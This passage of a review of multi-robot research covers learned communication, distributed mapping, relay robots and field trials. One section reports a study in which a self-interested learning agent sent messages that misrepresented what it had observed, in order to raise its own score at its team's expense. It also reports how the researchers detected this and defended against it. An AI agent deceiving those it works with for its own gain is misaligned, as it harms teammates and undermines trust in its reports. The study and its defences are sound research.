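Missing messages matter more in *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (Paulos, Chen and colleagues, 2019), in which the robots also learn what to send. Defenders move around a circle and try to catch intruders before they get inside. Defenders and intruders move at the same speed, and each capture removes one of each from the game. The expert sees all positions and matches defenders to intruders to catch as many as possible.

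Each defender has data only on its own position and the intruders it can see. It broadcasts a short message to the whole team, so no defender has to relay it. The network learns what to send and how to respond at the same time, with no preset meaning for the messages.

When defenders could see in all directions, the team came close to the expert with a single 8-bit number per message. The robots had learned to use the number's 256 possible values to send their own position on the circle, at about 1.4 degrees per value. They left out the intruders, which everyone could already see. When defenders could see only outwards, the team needed two such numbers per message to come close to the expert, and the messages also depended on which intruders the sender had spotted.

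Paulos and colleagues trained the network on teams of up to nine and tested it on teams of up to 15. It gradually fell behind the expert as teams grew beyond nine. In one game with 15 on each side, the learned team missed three intruders and the expert missed one.

In the alliance's own account, Piekarski and colleagues say that the method still produces meaningful policies when communication is completely cut off. Paulos and colleagues are less favourable in their paper, saying that without communication both versions "perform poorly" compared with the expert. They tested networks trained without messages from the start, so the results don't show what happens when a team that has learned to rely on messages loses them mid-game, which is the more likely result of jamming. They suggest randomly dropping messages during training to prepare for this, but don't test the idea.

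### When robots need to act differently

The controllers described so far give every robot the same policy, which is a problem when robots need to take on different roles. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) compared a shared policy with a separate policy for each robot. Both used a graph neural network and learned from rewards instead of copying an expert.

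A shared policy can still produce different behaviour if the robots observe different things. In one simulation, a heavy and a light robot earned a joint reward for reaching a high top speed while using little energy. The best solution was for the light robot to move and the heavy one to stay still. Under the shared policy, both robots started with the same push, the light one moved faster, and the policy then used the difference in speed to tell them apart. When the researchers added errors to the observations, the policy sometimes mixed the robots up and drove the heavy one.

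In another task, a large and a small robot joined by a rigid bar had to pass through a wall with one large and one small gap. Nothing in their observations indicated their size. The shared policy never got them through, but a separate policy for each robot did.

The effect of noise was clearest when two identical robots carried an unevenly weighted bar through a single gap. Without noise, the robots succeeded whether they used separate policies or a shared one. With a noise level of 0.2 during training, they succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with separate policies and less than 40 per cent with a shared one.

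Bettini and colleagues also tested two real ground robots that met in a corridor too narrow for both, with space to pull aside in the middle. In simulation, robots with separate policies and robots sharing one policy completed all ten runs within 15 seconds. On the real robots, separate policies did as well as in simulation, but the shared policy finished only five of ten runs within a minute. It relied on small differences in velocity to determine which robot should give way, and noisy measurements made the robots keep swapping roles.

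However, training separate policies is usually slower, because each robot learns only from its own experience. The network also no longer treats robots as interchangeable. A robot added to the team has no policy of its own, so the team can't easily grow from four robots to 100. Specialisation may also make losing a robot more serious. If the only robot that has learned to give way breaks down, a replacement with the other policy might block the corridor. The experiments used fixed pairs of robots, so they don't measure this risk.

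### When one robot's messages mislead the others

Robots that learn what messages to send can also learn to deceive. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team in a simulated grid world. They then replaced one robot with a self-interested one, rewarded only for its own results, and trained it while the rest of the team's policy stayed fixed. The new robot's reward had no term for harming or misleading the others.

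The simulations used three tasks. In the first, six robots earned points for entering cells that no robot had visited. The second was similar, but only cells in one half of the grid counted. In the third, 16 robots had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way. The table gives average scores per robot.

| Task | Original team | Team with a silent self-interested robot | Team with a communicating one | Self-interested robot when silent | Self-interested robot when communicating |
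|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting cells | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Visiting cells in one half | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Communication raised the self-interested robot's score by 112 to 229 per cent. To find out why, the researchers trained another network to take a robot's message and reconstruct what that robot had observed. The cooperative robots' messages matched their observations, but the self-interested robot's messages misrepresented what it had observed, including which cells the team had already covered. In the first task, the misled team scored below the 63.2 reached by a team trained without communication.

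The deception depended on competition. When the researchers separated the areas so that the robots no longer competed for the same cells, communication made no difference to the scores. The team recovered when it continued training alongside the self-interested robot. In the first task, the team's average score rose to 60.8 and the self-interested robot's fell to 32.9, less than it had scored when it did not communicate.

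Retraining is a slow defence for a team in the middle of a mission, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave for future work the case where both sides keep learning. The filters that Yu and colleagues use against false values are also hard to apply to learned messages, because these are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence that needs no retraining and is based on how neighbours have been observed to behave.

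### Learning from maps and messages together

More recent work by the alliance connects these networks to the robots' own maps. Agarwal, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2024) train the whole perception-action-communication loop in *LPAC*. On each robot, one neural network condenses a local map into a short list of numbers, a graph neural network exchanges data with neighbouring robots, and a third network sets the robot's velocity.

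This task is also called coverage, but here robots have to station themselves near important places instead of visiting each one. The team's score is the sum, over all points, of each point's importance multiplied by its squared distance to the nearest robot, and a lower score is better. The robots don't know beforehand where the important places are. In training, 32 robots searched a 1,024-metre square for 32 such places. Each robot could see only a 64-metre square around itself and had a radio range of 128 metres, so from random starting positions it had an average of 1.4 other robots within range.

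The expert had information on all the important places. The researchers also compared the network with two versions of a standard method in which each robot repeatedly moves to the weighted centre of the area closest to it. The centralised version pools everything the robots have seen, while in the distributed version each robot uses its own observations and its neighbours' positions. As the team grew from 32 to 128 robots in a proportionally larger area, the learned controller's cost stayed at about twice the expert's. The costs of the centralised and distributed versions were about 2.5 and 2.8 times the expert's.

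A distributed controller could beat a centralised one here because robots using the standard methods settle quickly around the first important places they find. The learned controller kept the robots moving, so they saw more of the area. Its advantage therefore comes partly from better exploration and is not evidence that distributed control is better in general. Because the cost uses squared distances, a doubled cost means distances only about 40 per cent longer if they all grow by the same proportion.

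This study supersedes the results in *Coverage Control in Multi-Robot Systems via Graph Neural Networks* (Gosrich, Mayya and colleagues, 2021), which addressed the same task. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the earlier controller assumed full communication and relied on hand-designed inputs, while theirs works with a limited radio range and learns from maps. Their study doesn't replace the 2020 study of visiting waypoints, which is a different task. But it avoids that study's main gap, because the expert could still be computed for 128 robots and gives a near-optimal solution for comparison.

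The controller works less well when there is little to find. With 64 robots but only eight important places, it did 9 per cent worse than the standard distributed method. On maps of traffic lights in 50 US cities, its score, where lower is better, was about 1.9 times the expert's where there were more than 30 lights, but around 3.5 times where there were few. Increasing the radio range improved the results up to 512 metres and worsened them beyond that, possibly because adding up messages from many neighbours makes it harder to tell which robot sent what.

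Agarwal and colleagues tested how errors in the robots' positions affected performance, which fell noticeably only when the errors reached about 20 metres. They did not test lost messages, delays or broken robots, though they call such tests essential for judging the system's resilience. The team has no single point of failure, but a robot that fails also stops passing on messages. Robots have 1.4 neighbours on average, so many have no other route to the rest of the team.

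Recent research in the wider field addresses some of the other weaknesses. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (2025) designs the network to be stable rather than relying on training to make it so, and reports that the controller still works when the number of robots changes. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) lets people instruct the team in ordinary language. Each robot has its own copy of a network that tracks the current stage of the task, so it can start the next stage without waiting for a central computer.

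## What trials with real robots and people found

Trials on hardware can uncover failures that programmers did not build into their simulated sensors and radio links. The alliance's most detailed results come from a shared mapping system that its researchers developed over several years. Smaller experiments covered radio relays, lost sensors and the people who operate the robots.

### How robots build one map without a central computer

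A robot without GPS has to work out its position while it maps its surroundings, a task called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Small errors in measuring its own motion add up, so after several hundred metres its estimated position may be off by tens of metres. In a team, each robot also starts its map at a different point, and at first none has the information needed to fit the maps together.

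Chang, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Kimera-Multi*, presented a system of the same name that addresses both problems in five steps:

1. Each robot maps alone. It uses cameras and motion sensors to estimate its own path and build a 3-D surface, with labels such as "building" or "road".
2. When two robots come within radio range, they exchange short summaries of their images. If two summaries look alike, one robot requests more detail and calculates how the two viewpoints relate to each other.
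3. The robots discard matches that are probably false.
4. They jointly correct their paths. Each robot adjusts its own path to fit its motion measurements and the remaining matches, shares only the positions involved in matches, and repeats this until the changes become small.
5. Each robot bends its own map to fit its corrected path.

The third step matters because many places look alike. Suppose robot 1 passes a red door and then a fountain 50 metres further on. If robot 2 seems to pass the same door and fountain but measures 200 metres between them, at least one of the two matches is probably false. The first version of Kimera-Multi compared matches in this way and kept the largest set it could find that were all consistent with each other.

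Chang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated robots in each of two scenes, a city and a camp. In the city, the typical position error was 2.4 metres. It was 6.1 metres when the robots aligned their maps using a single match, and 1.5 metres with a centralised calculation. In the camp, the distributed and centralised errors were both 2.3 metres. The robots sent 21 to 38 per cent as much data as a centralised system that transmits image features.

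Correcting the maps also raised the share of correctly labelled points in the combined city map from 68 to 84 per cent. However, the simulator supplied the correct label for everything in the images, so these figures don't reflect the recognition mistakes a real robot would make. The simulated robots were also always within radio range.

### Mapping with real robots

In a second paper titled *Kimera-Multi*, Tian, Chang and colleagues (2021) replaced the filter for false matches because it often discarded correct ones too. The new method starts with an easier version of the problem and gradually reduces the influence of matches that fit badly. In a simulation of the grounds of Medfield State Hospital in Massachusetts, the position error was 64 metres with no filter, 12.5 metres with the old one and 3.9 metres with the new one.

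They then used a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, to record three routes at the real hospital and three at MIT, treating each route as if a separate robot had recorded it. Each route ended where it began, so they measured how far apart the system placed the start and end.

| Site and robot | Distance (m) | Error when mapping alone (m) | Error with Kimera-Multi (m) | Error with a centralised calculation (m) |
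|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medfield, robot 0 | 600 | 18.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Medfield, robot 1 | 860 | 14.84 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medfield, robot 2 | 728 | 24.55 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MIT, robot 0 | 515 | 49.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| MIT, robot 1 | 570 | 24.19 | 33.13 | 21.56 |
| MIT, robot 2 | 610 | 29.35 | 1.26 | 1.17 |

The tiny errors at Medfield are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because one correct match between the start and end of a route can bring this error close to zero even if the middle of the route is wrong.

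The MIT results show how much the system depends on matches between different robots. At Medfield it found 801 possible matches and accepted 378, but at MIT it found three and accepted two. With the default settings, it rejected the only match linking one robot to the rest and misplaced that robot's route. More rounds of calculation fixed the alignment but took 14 minutes instead of 50 seconds. Even then, robot 1's error was larger than when it mapped alone.

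In *Resilient and Distributed Multi-Robot Visual SLAM*, Tian, Chang and colleagues (2023) moved to much larger trials on the MIT campus. Six Jackals covered 6.0 kilometres in about 20 minutes, mostly outdoors. Eight covered 6.8 kilometres in the tunnels under the campus, and eight covered 7.8 kilometres on a mixed route, each in almost 30 minutes. People drove all the robots by remote control, so the trials tested mapping but not the robots' ability to choose where to go.

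To compare methods fairly, the researchers replayed the recordings in real time on robots connected by a real wireless network. On the mixed route, Kimera-Multi had a typical position error of 7.7 metres, about 0.8 per cent of the average distance each robot drove, compared with 5.8 metres for a centralised system. The distributed correction took 174 seconds on average, while the centralised one took less than two.

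Even without simulated disconnections, the network lost between 20 and 46 per cent of data packets, depending on the route, and some messages in the tunnels took almost eight seconds to arrive. Tian and colleagues also simulated three kinds of disconnection:

- Each robot lost contact three times at random, for 90 seconds each time.
- Robots could communicate only within 75 metres of each other, with others passing on messages.
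- Robots could communicate only within 75 metres of a base station, which was closest to conditions in the live trials.

Random disconnections delayed the distributed system more than the centralised one, because the robots need many rounds of messages to correct the paths together. The distributed system had an advantage when robots were out of the base station's range but still in contact with each other, because they could keep improving their maps. None of these tests removed the base station permanently, although the main reason for a distributed design is to avoid depending on it.

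Some of the best evidence on robot failure came from a live trial in which three of eight robots failed by accident, two because their batteries ran out and one because it lost its camera. The system still produced reasonable paths for the other five. This was one trial, and it shows only that mapping continued. Nobody measured whether the five robots could have taken over the failed robots' work.

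Tian and colleagues report that the system finds too many possible matches indoors and too few outdoors, and that it often misses a match when two robots pass the same place in opposite directions. In the tunnels, the search for matches sometimes used most of the radio capacity and interfered with correcting the paths. In one live trial, the robots stopped correcting too early and left a large error in part of the map.

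### Relays that follow the robots

Robots that meet on a schedule accept gaps in radio contact, while relay robots try to prevent them. Mox, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2020), in *Mobile Wireless Network Infrastructure on Demand*, divide the robots into a task team, which moves as its work requires, and a network team, which only relays data. Each user requests a minimum data rate and a level of confidence. A planner looks for routes through the network that satisfy:

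average rate − z × standard deviation ≥ required rate

The value of z is about 0.52 for 70 per cent confidence and 1.64 for 95 per cent. Suppose one route has an average rate of 0.5, another has 0.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. At 70 per cent confidence, sending all the data by the faster route supports a rate of 0.40, while splitting it evenly supports 0.38. At 95 per cent, splitting is better (0.22 compared with 0.17) because the two routes are unlikely to be slow at the same time. The planner then tries small random moves of the relays and keeps those that leave more room above the required rate.

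In simulation, three robots patrolled a circle with a radius of 20 metres. One relay couldn't support the required rate. Three moving relays supported it throughout, while three fixed ones sometimes failed to. Six relays were enough even when fixed, so mobility helped most when relays were scarce.

Mox and colleagues flew three quadrotors outdoors, with one relaying data between a base and a roaming robot. As the roaming robot flew away, its direct link to the base failed, but the data rate through the relay stayed steady. Piekarski and colleagues describe a larger test in which quadrotors patrolled a circle about 30 metres across, too wide for direct communication at the required rate. The patrol lost its connection after about 75 seconds, but then the relays started working and restored a reliable data rate.

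These tests show that relays can repair a network after robots move apart, but not that the network can survive losing a relay. The system also relies on one quadrotor to plan for the whole team, which creates the single point of failure that the alliance wants to avoid.

In *A Networked Multi-Agent System for Mobile Wireless Infrastructure on Demand* (2023), Calvo-Fullana, Gerasimenko and colleagues later tested replacing a relay, both in simulation and with real quadrotors. The US National Science Foundation and Spain's research agency funded the work, not the alliance. One quadrotor still did the planning, but every quadrotor had enough computing power to run its own copy of the planner. In one simulated patrol, two fixed relays failed to provide the required service 28 per cent of the time, while two moving relays never failed. The researchers call the fixed arrangement naive, so better-placed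 fixed relays might have narrowed the gap.

### Replacing a lost sensor

A robot that loses a sensor may still be useful if a neighbour can supply the missing data. *Resilient Monitoring in Heterogeneous Multi-robot Systems through Network Reconfiguration* (2020) describes a method based on "one-hop observability", which means each robot can estimate what it is monitoring from its own sensors and those of its direct neighbours.

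Suppose a robot needs both the direction and the distance of a drone to locate it. If the robot's distance sensor breaks, the method searches for new radio links that would connect the robot to one with a working distance sensor. A controller then moves the robots close enough to form those links. If no other robot has a suitable sensor, rearranging the links can't help.

Piekarski and colleagues report a hardware test in which ground robots used the method to estimate the positions of five flying quadrotors. They describe the test as a successful validation but don't state how large the errors were or how long the team took to recover.

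Researchers also trained an individual legged robot to adapt when its body or surroundings changed. They used about 30 minutes of real-world data from varied conditions so that the robot could quickly update its predictions of how it would move. In experiments with simulated and real robots, the method adapted to changes such as mechanical damage or unexpected terrain in less than a second. This could help a team keep using a damaged robot, but the other robots would still need to learn what it could no longer do.

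### Combining the methods in one mission

In route reconnaissance, the first of the alliance's two cross-disciplinary experiments, robots have to cross a town and find threats along the way, starting with little or no information about the town. Buildings or jammers may interrupt their radio contact. Under the plan, researchers could vary the size and complexity of the area, the radio conditions, the speed of events, and the number and types of robots.

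Piekarski and colleagues list six planned measurements:

- The time the team takes to cross the area, possibly compared with a team of people.
- The longest delay before information found by one robot reaches the other robots that need it.
- The delay before that information reaches teammates waiting at the start.
- The accuracy with which the team finds and classifies obstacles and threats.
- The time it takes to detect objects.
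- The time before the opposing side detects the team.

These would be good measures of whether a mixed team is useful, but the 2022 report gives no values for them. The later campus trials measured map accuracy and message delay. Those results can't replace the missing values, because a message can arrive quickly while the receiving robot takes minutes to add its contents to the map.

The mixed air and ground trials of late 2020 took place near Boston and Philadelphia. In May 2021, researchers tested Kimera-Multi, a method for matching maps made from the air and the ground, and a planner that keeps a quadrotor out of sight. In an example mission at Medfield, a Jackal and a quadrotor followed separate routes. When the Jackal detected an object of interest, the quadrotor left its route to inspect it. The account does not describe how often the robots succeeded or how often a person had to step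 in.

Perimeter defence was at an earlier stage, and all the results in the 2022 report come from simulation. In one scenario, 15 large ground robots patrolled. In another, six ground robots defended two areas against six flying intruders, while other aerial robots detected intruders and relayed messages. Piekarski and colleagues say this showed the team could carry out manoeuvres against another swarm, but they don't report how many intruders it stopped. They still planned to test how the full system would respond to sudden changes in the attack.

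According to Piekarski and colleagues, the alliance's research was already moving into two other Army Research Laboratory programmes, AI for Maneuver and Mobility and Emerging Overmatch Technologies. Both are research programmes, so this doesn't mean soldiers were using the software.

### Choosing operators and giving them authority

People differ in how well they control several robots, but methods for dividing up tasks often treat all operators as equally capable. A 2021 study by Kolb and colleagues, summarised by Piekarski and colleagues, examined whether short cognitive tests could identify suitable operators. A test of situational awareness predicted how well people drove robots remotely, and a five-minute test of reasoning about networks predicted how well they kept a group of robots connected by radio. The tests didn't predict performance on every task, so a good score on one is not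 evidence of a general talent for controlling robots.

The study also doesn't show that a team performs better when its commander assigns people by their scores. Piekarski and colleagues say such assignments help, but cite work that was still in preparation.

In one of the alliance's navigation methods, a person stops the robot during training when it behaves unsafely, and the robot learns from those stops. The trained robot drove several kilometres along pavements in Berkeley using only its camera. One person can watch and stop a single robot this way, but would find it difficult to do the same for dozens.

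The alliance has published much less about how much authority people should have over a whole team. The 2022 report's section on human interaction covers operators' abilities, communication and task assignment, but sets no rules about which decisions need a person's approval or what the robots should do if they lose contact with that person. Such rules may exist elsewhere in Army policy. They matter particularly for perimeter defence, where robots must intercept and neutralise intruders, possibly while the enemy is jamming the robots' radios.

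### Missions in ordinary language

More recent field research aims to let people give a team its mission in ordinary language. Earlier language-based planners mostly controlled one robot in a small, orderly space such as a building. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes the first system to carry out such missions with a team of aerial and ground robots in unknown surroundings. It combines language-based planning with opportunistic communication, in which robots exchange data when they happen to have contact. The researchers tested it over kilometre-scale distances in semi-urban and rural areas.

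This makes a team easier to instruct, but it also adds a kind of failure that the mapping and radio trials don't cover. If an operator asks the robots to check "the bridge" and the area has two, they can't tell from even a perfect map which one the operator meant.
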